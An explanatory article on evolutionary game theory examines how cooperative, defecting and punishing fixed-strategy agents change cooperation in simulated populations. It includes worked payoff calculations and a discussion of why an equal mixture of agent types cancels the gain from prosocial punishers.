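# Why mixing different fixed-strategy agents can undo the cooperation gained from cooperative ones

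## What are fixed-strategy agents, and how is their effect on cooperation measured?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads through a population whose members repeatedly play games with one another. Each game gives both players a payoff, and strategies spread when their payoffs are high and decline when they are low. Biologists usually assume that this happens because successful players have more offspring. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) explains that the same mathematics fits cultural change, in which people copy others who are doing better and need no deeper analysis of the game.

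A fixed-strategy agent plays one preset strategy and never changes it, whatever it earns. Papers also call these agents bots, zealots, committed individuals or autonomous agents. The other players in the model are ordinary players, who can switch strategies. Researchers add fixed-strategy agents to test whether a minority of them can move ordinary players towards cooperation. Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans*, found that agents which cooperate and punish defectors can increase cooperation, but that the gain disappears when four different kinds of agent are added together in equal numbers. A journal version, *Prosocial punishment bots breed social punishment in human player*, appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* in 2024. All the "humans" in the study are simulated players who follow a copying rule.

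### Three games

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each can confess and incriminate the other, or keep quiet. Confessing gets a suspect a lighter sentence whatever the other does, so both confess, although both would have received lighter sentences if both had kept quiet. In the general version, the players cooperate or defect, with four possible payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. A prisoner's dilemma is any such game with T > R > P > S.

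Shen and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up an amount c so that the other player gains a larger amount b. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains b and the cooperator loses c. Dividing every payoff by b − c and writing r for c/(b − c) leaves r as the only parameter. Each player then gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 1 + r and the cooperator gets −r. For example, if c is 1 and b is 6, r is 0.2.

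The dilemma strength, r, is how much a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 1 + r and cooperating earns 1. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −r. In many other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain depends on the other player's choice.

Players in these games can have two motives for defecting. One is greed, when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one (T > R). The other is fear, when being the only cooperator gives a lower payoff than mutual defection (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, and two other standard games have one each.

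In the snowdrift game, two people are trapped at opposite ends of a snowed-in road. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. The ordering is T > R > S > P, so greed is still a reason to defect but fear is not. In the stag hunt, which *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) traces to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the other to cooperate does best to hunt the stag. The ordering is R > T > P > S, so the only reason to defect is fear.

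Without fixed-strategy agents, and with players who follow payoffs, the outcome depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up defecting unless everyone starts out cooperating. In the snowdrift game, defecting gives the higher payoff when cooperators are common, and cooperating does when they are rare, so the population settles into a mixture where the share of cooperators is S/(S + T − 1), taking R as 1 and P as 0. In the stag hunt, the same formula gives a tipping point. A population that starts with a larger share of cooperators than this moves to full cooperation, and one that starts with a smaller share moves to full defection.

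*Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies all three games with agents added. Its snowdrift game has T = 1.2 and S = 0.5, so the resting point is 0.5/0.7, or about 71% cooperators. Its stag hunt has T = 0.6 and S = −0.2, so the tipping point is one third cooperators.

### Adding punishment

Shen and colleagues add a second stage to the prisoner's dilemma. After seeing what the other player did, a player may pay a cost γ to fine them β. The model has four strategies. An unconditional cooperator (C) cooperates and never punishes, and a defector (D) defects and never punishes. A prosocial punisher (CP) cooperates and fines defectors. An antisocial punisher (DP) defects and fines cooperators. The model leaves out defectors who punish defectors and cooperators who punish cooperators.

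Each entry below is what the row player earns from meeting the column player.

| | Against C | Against CP | Against D | Against DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 | 1 | −r | −(r + β) |
| **CP** | 1 | 1 | −(r + γ) | −(r + γ + β) |
| **D** | 1 + r | 1 + r − β | 0 | 0 |
| **DP** | 1 + r − γ | 1 + r − γ − β | 0 | 0 |

The last entry in the CP row gives the prosocial punisher's payoff against an antisocial punisher. The prosocial punisher cooperates while its opponent defects, which costs it r. It then pays γ to fine the defector, and the antisocial punisher fines it β for cooperating. The study fixes γ at 0.1 and β at 0.3, so with r = 0.2 the prosocial punisher receives −0.6. Its opponent receives 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.8. The study deliberately uses a fairly weak fine to test whether agents can make punishment work when it would struggle by itself.

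The C and CP rows show why it would struggle. The two strategies earn the same against cooperators of either kind, but C earns γ more against defectors of either kind because it doesn't punish them. An unconditional cooperator among punishers is therefore a second-order free rider, since it benefits from punishment without contributing to it. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who do not punish gradually displace those who do, until punishers are scarce and ordinary free riders can exploit everybody again.

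Without antisocial punishers, prosocial punishers are too scarce to deter defection when they make up less than r/β of the population, where r is what a defector gains per meeting and β is what it loses whenever the other player is a prosocial punisher. With r = 0.2 and β = 0.3, that threshold is two thirds. Defectors can't invade a population made up entirely of prosocial punishers, because they would earn 0.9 where everyone else earns 1. But unconditional cooperators can drift in, since they earn exactly as much as the punishers when there are no defectors. Once unconditional cooperators exceed a third of the population, defectors earn more than they do and can invade.

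Antisocial punishers make this worse. If they are a tenth of the population, the average cooperator loses 0.03 per meeting to their fines. To restore the balance, prosocial punishers have to take another 0.03 from the average defector, which raises the share of prosocial punishers needed from 67% to 77% of the population. A prosocial punisher also does worse against an antisocial punisher than any other strategy does, as the table shows.

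The simulations support this even when the temptation to defect is tiny. Shen and colleagues found that with r at 0.01 and no agents, cooperation of either kind emerged only if prosocial punishers made up more than 27% of the starting population, with the other three strategies sharing the rest equally. A population split equally among the four strategies starts with 25% prosocial punishers, just below that threshold.

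García and Traulsen (2019) point out in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* that for a long time most models of punishment ruled out antisocial strategies from the start. Rand and Nowak instead allowed the full set of punishing strategies in a public goods game, a many-player relative of the prisoner's dilemma in which people pay into a common pool. Punishment then no longer raised cooperation, according to the summary in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*.

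But antisocial punishment also costs γ, so plain defectors free-ride on antisocial punishers just as unconditional cooperators free-ride on prosocial ones. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, found that on a network this free-riding can be enough to make prosocial punishment work again. They gave both sides the same fine and the same cost, as the table above does, so that neither had a built-in advantage.

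### How strategies spread

Besides a payoff table, a model needs a rule that determines who changes strategy and when. This literature mostly uses two such rules.

The older one is the replicator equation. If x is the share of players using some strategy, π is what that strategy earns on average, and π̄ is what the whole population earns on average, then

dx/dt = x(π − π̄).

A strategy's share grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. With only cooperators and defectors present, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D), where x is the share of cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 0.2, the payoff difference π_C − π_D is always −0.2. Starting from an even split, cooperation initially falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 per unit of time and keeps falling towards zero. Because of the factor x(1 − x), a strategy that nobody uses can never come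 back.

Roca and colleagues list the assumptions needed to derive this equation: an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutation, and a rate of change proportional to the difference in payoffs. Under the copying rule that corresponds to the equation, players never switch to a strategy that earns less than their own, though real people presumably do this fairly often.

The Fermi rule, which borrows a function from statistical physics, allows for such mistakes. It is still in common use, for example in *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026). The model draws two players at random. If they use the same strategy, nothing happens. If they differ, the player using strategy j switches to the other player's strategy i with probability

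P(j→i) = 1/[1 + exp((Πj − Πi)/κ)],

where Πj and Πi are the payoffs of the two strategies. The number κ measures noise, and its inverse 1/κ is the imitation strength. (Guo and colleagues write K for 1/κ.)

Suppose a cooperator compares itself with a defector who earns 0.2 more. With κ = 10 (weak imitation), payoffs hardly matter: the cooperator switches with probability 50.5%, and a defector making the opposite comparison switches with probability 49.5%. With κ = 0.1, these probabilities are 88% and 12%. With κ = 0.01 (strong imitation), the cooperator is practically certain to switch, while the defector switches about twice in a billion comparisons.

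Shen and colleagues use κ = 0.1 in their main results and count it as weak imitation. The label is relative, since players still pick the better earner nearly nine times out of ten when the payoff gap is 0.2.

The preprint's main text prints the rule with the sign reversed. As printed, the cooperator in the example would copy the better-earning defector 12% of the time, and players would tend to switch to whichever strategy earns less. The supplement and the verbal description next to the misprint both give the rule correctly. The main-text passage also pairs weak imitation with κ close to zero, when κ should be very large. These look like typesetting errors rather than errors in the calculations, because a population that followed the reversed rule would not drift into defection as the simulated ones do.

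### What the agents change

Fixed-strategy agents can act on ordinary players in two ways.

The payoff effect is the change in what ordinary players earn from each strategy when some of their meetings are with agents. Suppose prosocial punishers that never change strategy make up a third of the population, and all the ordinary players are plain defectors. A defector meets an agent a third of the time and loses 0.3 each time, or 0.1 per meeting on average. With r = 0.2, the advantage of defecting over plain cooperation drops from 0.2 to 0.1. Only differences between strategies' payoffs matter, because both rules of change compare payoffs. An agent that raised every strategy's payoff by the same amount would therefore have no meaningful payoff effect.

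The imitation effect arises because ordinary players may copy an agent, but the agent never copies anyone. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) attributes the benefit of committed cooperators to this kind of exposure. They make ordinary players more likely to encounter a cooperator, and cooperation rises when those players put less weight on material payoffs.

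Only some models include the imitation effect. In Guo and colleagues' replicator equations, agents alter payoffs, but ordinary players copy only one another. In their pairwise version, which uses the Fermi rule, ordinary players may also copy agents. Shen and colleagues let ordinary players copy agents throughout.

Whether ordinary players can copy the agents can make a large difference. In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 0.2 and no punishment, suppose every ordinary player defects and unconditional cooperators are added until they make up a third of the population. Under the replicator equation, the ordinary players never change, because they copy only each other and none of them cooperates. Under the Fermi rule with κ = 0.1, a defector picks an agent as its model a third of the time and then switches with probability 12%, so about 4% of comparisons produce a new cooperator. With κ = 10,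 about 16% do. Many of these new cooperators will later switch back, but cooperation cannot die out for good while the agents remain. Comparing two papers on the subject therefore requires knowing whether each lets players copy the agents.

Ordinary players in these models do not know which players are agents. They meet strangers, play once and carry no reputation from one game to the next. Shen and colleagues call this anonymity a critical assumption, and they expect that if people could identify the bots, the outcome would depend largely on how people feel about them.

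Who can meet whom also matters. In a well-mixed population, each player is equally likely to meet any other. On a square lattice, each player plays with and copies only its four neighbours. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many connections and most players have only a few, so an agent on a hub reaches far more players than one elsewhere.

The effect is measured by the share of ordinary players who cooperate once the population has settled down. The agents are excluded because counting them would raise the cooperation rate even if no player changed strategy. For example, if 20 of 100 players cooperate and a researcher adds 50 agents that always cooperate, the overall rate rises from 20% to 47%. In the model with punishment, unconditional cooperators and prosocial punishers both count as cooperating. For their lattice results, Shen and colleagues place 10,000 participants on the grid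 and assign each ordinary player one of the four strategies with equal probability. They run the simulation for 100,000 steps, and each player gets an average of one chance to update per step. They then average the results over the last 5,000 steps and over 20 separate runs.

The agent density ρ measures the amount of agents, but its definition depends on the setting. In the well-mixed equations, ρ is the number of agents per ordinary player, so agents make up ρ/(1 + ρ) of the population. On the networks in the same preprint, ρ is the agents' share of all participants. At a density of 0.5, agents are therefore a third of the well-mixed population but half of the network population, so results from the two settings at the same ρ are not quite comparable.

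## When do cooperative or punishing agents raise cooperation on their own?

### Unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma

Agents that always cooperate can bring a whole population to cooperate, even when every ordinary player would earn more by defecting. How many agents this takes depends on how closely players follow payoffs when they copy. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, derived an exact condition for an infinite, well-mixed population. The game is a borderline prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, T > 1 and S = P = 0, so greed gives a reason to defect but fear does not. Everyone ends up cooperating if

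T ≤ 1 + y/w.

T is the payoff a defector gets against a cooperator. The number of agents per ordinary player is y, the same quantity as ρ in the well-mixed equations of Shen and colleagues. The selection intensity w runs from 0 to 1 and plays the same role as imitation strength. Each player's fitness is 1 − w plus w times its average payoff. At w = 0 all players have the same fitness and copying is random, while at w = 1 fitness equals the average payoff.

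At each step, one ordinary player picks somebody from the whole population, agents included, and takes over that player's strategy. Fitter players are proportionally more likely to serve as the model. Let x be the share of ordinary players who cooperate. For every ordinary player there are then x + y cooperators to copy, counting the agents, and 1 − x defectors. Defectors turn into cooperators at a rate proportional to (1 − x)(x + y)f_C, where f_C is a cooperator's fitness. Ordinary cooperators turn into defectors at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)f_D. The factor 1 − x appears in both, so cooperation grows whenever

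(x + y)f_C > x f_D.

The inequality always holds at x = 0, because there are agents to copy and no ordinary cooperators to lose. Masuda shows that if it also holds at x = 1, it holds everywhere in between. Near x = 1 almost everyone cooperates, so a cooperator earns 1 and has a fitness of 1, while a rare defector earns T and has a fitness of 1 + w(T − 1). The inequality becomes 1 + y > 1 + w(T − 1), so the agents' extra numbers, y, must exceed the defector's extra fitness, w(T − 1). This rearranges into Masuda's condition.

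When T = 1.5 and w = 0.1, the threshold is y = 0.05, or one agent for every 20 ordinary players. When w = 1, it rises to y = 0.5, so agents must make up a third of the population. Some cooperation remains below the threshold. With w = 1, the share of ordinary players who cooperate settles at y/(T − 1), so one agent for every ten ordinary players keeps 20% of them cooperating.

All of this gain comes from the imitation effect. The payoff effect works against it, because an unconditional cooperator gives 1 to a cooperator and T to a defector, so each extra agent widens the defectors' payoff lead. This is why the agents raise cooperation much more when players give little weight to payoffs.

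In a finite population, even one such agent guarantees that everyone eventually cooperates, because full cooperation is the only state the population cannot leave. Nakajima and Masuda (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, therefore asked how long this takes, and they found the same threshold. The number of updates per player grows only logarithmically with population size when T is below the threshold, but exponentially when T is above it, so a large population would in practice never reach full cooperation in the second case.

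Masuda also tried the Fermi rule, at an imitation strength of 0.5, and got broadly similar results. But at higher imitation strengths the agents need far greater numbers. Near full cooperation, a cooperator who compares itself with a defector is exp((T − 1)/κ) times as likely to switch as a defector making the opposite comparison. The agents can make up for this only if

1 + y > exp((T − 1)/κ).

The same reasoning applies to Shen and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma without punishment, with r in place of T − 1. If r = 0.2 and κ = 10, slightly more than two agents per hundred ordinary players are enough for full cooperation. The number needed per hundred rises to about 22 with κ = 1 and more than 600 with κ = 0.1. If agents make up a third of the population, ordinary players end up cooperating 100% of the time with κ = 10 and about 8% with κ = 0.1.

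### The stag hunt and the snowdrift game

In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2020) compared three games under the Fermi rule with κ = 0.1. They simulated a well-mixed population of 10,000 players and replaced up to half of them with unconditional cooperators. These agents had little effect in the prisoner's dilemma, as the calculation above suggests. In the stag hunt, almost no ordinary players cooperated until the agents reached about 15% of the population, and then every ordinary player did.

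The jump occurs because cooperating in a stag hunt gives a higher payoff than defecting once enough others cooperate. Suppose the tipping point is one half and all the ordinary players start out defecting. If they switch only to strategies with higher payoffs, the agents must make up half of everyone to reach the tipping point by themselves. Weaker imitation lowers this requirement, because some ordinary players copy an agent even though doing so lowers their payoff, and these players also count towards the tipping point. Cardillo and Masuda's equations for such a game give no jump at an imitation strength of 100. The jump comes at about 0.4 agents per ordinary player (29% of everyone) at a strength of 10, and at about 0.08 (7%) at a strength of 1.

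Once a stag hunt has reached full cooperation, cooperation continues without the agents because cooperating then gives a higher payoff than defecting. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would collapse if the agents left.

In *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that in stag hunts with more than two players per game, a minority of unconditional cooperators makes it easier for cooperation to start but can lower the level at which it settles. In infinite populations, these agents can create a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors as well as a fully cooperative outcome.

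In the snowdrift game (also called hawk-dove), Cardillo and Masuda found that adding cooperative agents reduced cooperation among ordinary players. For example, when T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, a population without agents settles at 50% cooperators. If cooperative agents then make up 20% of the population, ordinary players who follow payoffs closely adjust until cooperating and defecting give the same payoff, which still happens when half of the whole population cooperates. In a population of 100, the agents supply 20 of the 50 cooperators, so only 30 of the 80 ordinary players need to cooperate, and their cooperation rate falls from 50% to 37.5%.

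Masuda's 2012 paper used the same game and reached the opposite result, with cooperation well above 50% across a wide range of settings. The results differ because of the copying rule. Masuda's players choose whom to copy from the whole population in proportion to fitness, so the number of cooperators strongly affects whom they copy even at w = 1. With the same 20% of agents and w = 1, cooperation among the ordinary players rises to 75%. Under the Fermi rule, a player with strong imitation almost never switches to a strategy that earns less, however many agents use it. Cardillo and Masuda found that the agents helped in the snowdrift game too once they lowered the imitation strength to 1. When they replaced the Fermi rule with a birth-death rule, they found a critical mass of about 0.3 in all three games.

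So whether cooperative agents help in the snowdrift game depends on how people copy one another. The same agents can raise cooperation by half under one copying rule and cut it by a quarter under another.

### Why punishing agents do better

Shen and colleagues mainly study agents that are prosocial punishers. They add these agents to a well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of all four strategies. Without the agents, cooperators never take over this population. At an agent density of 0.5, which means agents make up a third of everyone, the ordinary players all become prosocial punishers as long as r is below 0.3. A stronger dilemma requires more agents. The study found that unconditional cooperators also raise cooperation in a well-mixed population, but by much less.

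Payoffs explain part of the difference. In this game, a defector earns r more than a cooperator against any player that doesn't punish, so adding unconditional cooperators to a population without punishment doesn't change the defector's advantage. If prosocial punishers make up a third of the population, they reduce it by 0.1.

With r = 0.2, a cut of 0.1 is still not enough to make defecting unprofitable, so ordinary players have to do some of the punishing themselves. The imitation effect explains how they come to do so. At the start, a quarter of the ordinary players are prosocial punishers, and together with the agents they make up half the population. A defector earns about 0.13 more than a prosocial punisher. With κ = 0.1, a prosocial punisher who compares itself with a defector switches 79% of the time, while a defector who compares itself with a prosocial punisher switches 21% of the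 time. But defectors can copy the agents as well as the ordinary prosocial punishers, which gives them three times as many prosocial punishers to copy as there are who might switch away. As a result, players switch between the two strategies at nearly the same rate in each direction.

Meanwhile, prosocial punishment draws agents from the other strategies. Unconditional cooperators earn only 0.03 more than prosocial punishers, and about two cooperators take up prosocial punishment for every prosocial punisher who gives it up. Defectors also gain ground at first, at the expense of unconditional cooperators and antisocial punishers, but every new prosocial punisher makes defecting less profitable. Once only defectors and prosocial punishers are left, prosocial punishment grows from any starting mixture at this r.

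The agents also stop second-order free riders from spreading by drift once defection has died out. Free riders can copy both the agents and ordinary prosocial punishers, but only the ordinary punishers can switch to free riding. The number of free riders therefore shrinks steadily, even though they earn as much as the punishers.

The limit of 0.3 equals the size of the fine. A rare defector among prosocial punishers earns less than the punishers do below this limit and more above it.

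### Strong imitation removes the gain

Shen and colleagues found that their agents help only up to an imitation strength of about 10. Above that, defecting strategies take over. The main results use κ = 0.1, which corresponds to an imitation strength of 10, so they are at the upper limit of the range in which the agents work.

The supplement tests this with r at 0.1 and 0.3 and agents at a density of 0.5. The outcome makes sense given the payoffs. While defectors remain, second-order free riding earns a higher payoff than punishing, so ordinary players who nearly always copy the higher earner will stop punishing and only the agents will continue. The agents are a third of the population and reduce the average defector's payoff by 0.1, which at best cancels an r of 0.1 and is far too small to cancel an r of 0.3.

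The myopic best response rule almost isolates the payoff effect, because players do not copy each other. Instead, a player considers a randomly chosen alternative strategy, works out what that strategy would have earned against the same neighbours, and tends to switch if it would have earned more. Prosocial punishers still raised cooperation under this rule, but less than when players could copy them. Unconditional cooperators had little effect on a lattice, as expected if they influence others mainly by example.

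In simulations with prosocial punishers at a density of 0.5, the gain in cooperation persisted when players occasionally switched strategy at random (mutation). As mutation became more frequent, the population moved to defection.

### Agents on a lattice

On a square lattice, cooperators can survive without agents by forming clusters, because players inside a cluster mostly meet one another. Shen and colleagues found that prosocial punishers take over the lattice without agents when r is below about 0.17. With agents on half the sites, this limit rises only to about 0.2. In the well-mixed population, the limit reached 0.3 when agents made up a third of the population, so the lattice needs more agents for a smaller gain.

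The preprint attributes this to a "sticky effect". Ordinary prosocial punishers next to an agent get enough support to survive among defectors and free riders, but they are much worse at converting their own neighbours. The agents therefore keep the players around them cooperating, but cooperation doesn't spread widely, and players with no agent nearby benefit little. At r = 0.4, prosocial punishers stay below 10% of the ordinary players even when agents occupy half the sites.

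How the agents are arranged makes a large difference. Shen and colleagues put the same number of agents in one block, in stripes or in a checkerboard pattern, with r at 0.25. Prosocial punishment was most common where ordinary players had the most contact with agents. The full checkerboard is a poor test of persuasion, though, because all four of an ordinary player's neighbours are agents. Players copy only their neighbours, so the whole population must end up punishing.

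A second comparison again made half the sites agents and kept average contact with them the same across layouts. In one layout, the agents formed a checkerboard across half the lattice, with the rest packed into a block. Half of the ordinary players then had almost only agents to copy, and the other half had almost no contact with agents. At this dilemma strength, this layout produced more prosocial punishment than placing the agents at random or in stripes, so surrounding some players with agents worked better than giving everyone partial exposure.

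The sticky effect becomes more like a wave if players tend to copy the majority. Shen and colleagues added a probability α that a player adopts the most common strategy instead of using the Fermi rule. The results for prosocial punishers on the lattice were as follows.

| Chance of copying the majority | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no full takeover, even with 50% agents | prosocial punishment stays below 10% |
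| 5% | full takeover with 30% agents | prosocial punishment can reach 50% |
| 30% | full takeover with 15% agents | full takeover with 40% agents |

When players copy the majority, the patches of punishers around the agents grow into large, compact clusters whose members support one another. A player surrounded by punishers may join them even if a nearby defector earns more. But majority copying favours whichever strategy is common locally, whether or not it is cooperative, and agents that defected still reduced cooperation in the same simulations.

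### Hubs

The largest gains come from placing agents on the hubs of a scale-free network. When Shen and colleagues gave prosocial punishers the best-connected positions, the punishers had to make up just 2% of participants for a full takeover at r = 0.5, and about 10% at r = 1. With random placement, they had to make up 25% and 50%. Agents in poorly connected positions helped only slightly. None of these results required majority copying.

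These dilemmas are much too strong for the agents to overcome in a well-mixed population. At r = 0.5, a defector who meets a prosocial punisher still earns 1.2 after the fine, while a cooperator in its place would earn 1. The network makes up for this in two ways. A hub agent meets and fines far more players than other agents, and far more players can copy it. Hubs also collect payoffs from many neighbours. If those neighbours cooperate, a hub with 50 of them earns about 50, much more than a defector with three neighbours can earn, so the hub looks far more successful to that defector.

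That second advantage depends on players comparing total payoffs rather than averages per neighbour. Cardillo and Masuda found a similar boost with unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. On scale-free networks of 1,000 players, cooperation rose sharply once randomly placed agents passed 25% of the population. Their main simulations used total payoffs. When they divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results stayed broadly the same on more uniform networks but not on scale-free ones. Shen and colleagues also add up each player's payoffs from all its neighbours, so their figures of 2% and 10% may depend on this choice. It is far from clear that people judge a well-connected person's strategy by its total payoff.

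### How unconditional cooperators can harm cooperation

Cooperative agents don't always raise cooperation, even in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the summary by Shen and colleagues, *Spatial prisoner's dilemma games with zealous cooperators* (Matsuzawa, Tanimoto and Fukuda, 2016) found that such agents can destroy cooperation on a lattice. The preprint reports the same pattern in the game with punishment. Adding unconditional cooperators to a lattice under the Fermi rule lowered cooperation among the ordinary players, and adding more of them lowered it further.

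*Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation* (Zhang, 2022) models 10,000 players on a square lattice, with R = 1, S = P = 0 and a temptation T between 1 and 2 in the main comparisons. Ordinary players nearly always copy their richest neighbour if that neighbour earns more than they do. At T = 1.3, adding unconditional cooperators substantially reduced cooperation among the ordinary players. At T = 1.4, adding enough unconditional cooperators could eliminate cooperation among the ordinary players.

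The snapshots show defectors gathering around each agent that always cooperates and exploiting it. An ordinary cooperator in that position would soon switch to defection, and its neighbours would lose the payoffs they got from it. The agent never switches, so the defectors around it keep their high payoffs permanently.

An unconditional cooperator can make a nearby cluster of ordinary cooperators shrink. In a two-by-two block of ordinary cooperators surrounded by defectors, each member has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. If the temptation is 1.3, a defector at the edge touches one member and earns 1.3, so it copies the cooperator and the block grows. But if there is an unconditional cooperator on the defector's other side, the defector earns 2.6, which is more than the members of the block earn. The member next to it then copies the defector, and the block shrinks. When there are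 many unconditional cooperators, the defectors around them form walls that keep clusters of cooperators small and apart.

The same agents can be useful in a well-mixed population because it has no clusters for them to enclose. On a lattice, prosocial punishers also make defection less rewarding. At r = 0.2, after the fine, a defector gets less from each neighbouring prosocial punisher than a cooperator does. The punisher therefore gives its neighbours an example of cooperation to copy without rewarding them for defecting.

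### Defecting agents on their own

Shen and colleagues found that adding plain defectors or antisocial punishers reduced cooperation in every type of population and under every updating rule they tried. According to the American Institute of Physics, a well-mixed model by Majhi gave a similar result. Stubborn cooperators promoted cooperation and stubborn defectors impeded it, although players in that model were more likely to meet others with their own strategy.

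In the punishment game, even agents that defect without punishing anyone do more than give others a strategy to copy. They also lower punishers' payoffs, because they never change strategy and punishers have to keep paying to fine them. Suppose defecting agents are a third of a well-mixed population, r is 0.2, and every ordinary player but one is a prosocial punisher. The remaining player defects and earns about 0.03 more than the punishers. If the agents are antisocial punishers instead, they also fine the cooperators, and the defector earns 0.13 more than the punishers. If the agents are prosocial punishers, the defector earns 0.10 less than everyone else.

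Plain defectors can do less harm on a lattice without punishment. In Zhang's model at a temptation of 1.3, stubborn defectors slowed the growth of cooperation but did not change its final level when they were the only fixed-strategy agents. A cluster of cooperators that they blocked in one direction could still grow around them. At a temptation of 1.4, they also lowered the final level. Unconditional cooperators did more damage than the defectors at both temptations, because each one kept a ring of ordinary players defecting.

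## What happened when cooperative, defecting and punishing agents were added together?

When Shen and colleagues added all four kinds of agent in equal numbers, cooperation no longer rose as it had with unconditional cooperators or prosocial punishers alone. They ran this robustness check to see whether their main results depended on how they programmed the agents.

### The five conditions

The check compared five groups of agents. In four of them, every agent used the same strategy (C, D, CP or DP). In the fifth, a quarter of the agents used each strategy, and each agent kept the strategy it started with. The total agent density ρ was the same in all five groups, so each strategy in the mixed group had a density of ρ/4.

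Shen and colleagues varied the dilemma strength and the agent density together and repeated the comparison in several settings. Under the Fermi rule, they tested a well-mixed population, a square lattice and scale-free networks. On the lattice, they also tried a 5% and a 30% chance of copying the majority. Under the myopic best response rule, they report similar outcomes in the well-mixed population and on the lattice. They did not combine majority copying with scale-free networks.

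The well-mixed results are numerical solutions of equations for an infinite population, so they involve no chance and don't need to be repeated. The network results are averages over 20 simulation runs, which can be hard to interpret. An average of 50% cooperation could mean that half the players cooperated in every run, or that everyone cooperated in ten runs and nobody did in the other ten.

For each condition, the study measured the final share of each strategy among the ordinary players. It also measured the average social payoff, because a population can cooperate widely and still lose a lot by paying and imposing fines. Suppose r is 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and every ordinary player in a well-mixed population is a prosocial punisher. If all the agents are prosocial punishers too, each player earns 1 per meeting. With the equal mixture, each ordinary player would earn 0.76, because a sixth of its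 meetings would be with agents that defect. The preprint doesn't define the average social payoff, so it is unclear whether the agents' own earnings count towards it.

### How much of the gain disappeared?

Shen and colleagues report the result in one sentence of the preprint's discussion, writing that a diversity of agent behaviour "also destroys the cooperation-promotion effect brought by cooperative bots". By "cooperative bots" they mean both unconditional cooperators and prosocial punishers. The sentence doesn't include a cooperation rate or specify a population or copying rule. The supplement has a column of heat maps for the mixture in each setting, but the captions don't give any values for it either.

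"Destroys" could therefore mean that cooperation fell to the level without agents, stayed slightly above it, or fell below it. The claim also can't apply to both kinds of cooperative agent everywhere, because unconditional cooperators lowered cooperation when added alone on the lattice under the Fermi rule. Only prosocial punishers produced a gain there that the mixture could remove.

The table shows the percentage of ordinary players in the well-mixed population who end up cooperating when r is 0.2, the agent density is 0.5 and the players start out evenly split among the four strategies. These percentages were calculated from the preprint's equations and do not appear in the preprint.

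| κ | Imitation strength | No agents | C agents only | CP agents only | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0% | 8% | 100% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The first row uses the imitation strength of the main experiment. At that strength, the mixture leaves about 1% of ordinary players cooperating, 31% as antisocial punishers and 68% as plain defectors, so "destroys" is a fair description of this case.

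With weaker imitation, the loss is only partial. At κ = 10, players copy almost at random, so they end up resembling the agents, half of whom cooperate. The mixture then does much worse than either kind of cooperative agent alone, but much better than no agents. Shen and colleagues report how imitation strength changes the effect of prosocial punishers, but not of the mixture. Their finding therefore holds for players who follow payoffs fairly closely and isn't a general rule about mixed agents.

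The evidence for the networks is thinner because it consists of only the heat maps and that one sentence. Neither version of the study mentions the mixture in its abstract. The abstract of the journal version, *Prosocial punishment bots breed social punishment in human players* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024), contrasts prosocial punishers with agents that defect or punish antisocially, which "diminish overall cooperation levels". The mixture was a side result that the experiment was not designed to explain.

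### Too few punishers, or too many defectors?

Because the total density is fixed, switching from only prosocial punishers to the equal mixture cuts the number of prosocial punishers by three quarters and leaves half of the agents defecting. Cooperation could fall because too few helpful agents remain (dilution), because the other agents work against them (interference), or for both reasons.

Dilution alone could greatly reduce cooperation. In an equal mixture at a density of 0.5, prosocial punishers drop from a third of the well-mixed population to a twelfth. On the networks, where density means the agents' share of all participants, they drop from 50% to 12.5%. Shen and colleagues give thresholds of 15% or higher for a full takeover by randomly placed prosocial punishers, so in these settings the mixture contains too few of them even if the other agents do nothing.

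But dilution probably doesn't explain a complete loss of the gain on every network. Shen and colleagues found that on scale-free networks, more prosocial punishers always led to a better outcome, so a 12.5% share should produce some gain, though less than 50% would. If the mixture produced no gain at all, the other agents must have cancelled it. The text of the preprint doesn't give a cooperation rate for the mixture, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

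The most direct test is to compare the mixture with prosocial punishers alone at a quarter of the density. If cooperation is equally low in both, dilution is enough to explain the loss. If it is higher with prosocial punishers alone, the other three kinds of agent reduce cooperation on balance. This test may not require new simulations, because the study already varied the density of prosocial punishers. Its results at a density of 0.125 are the right comparison for a mixture at 0.5. The preprint instead compares the conditions at equal total density.

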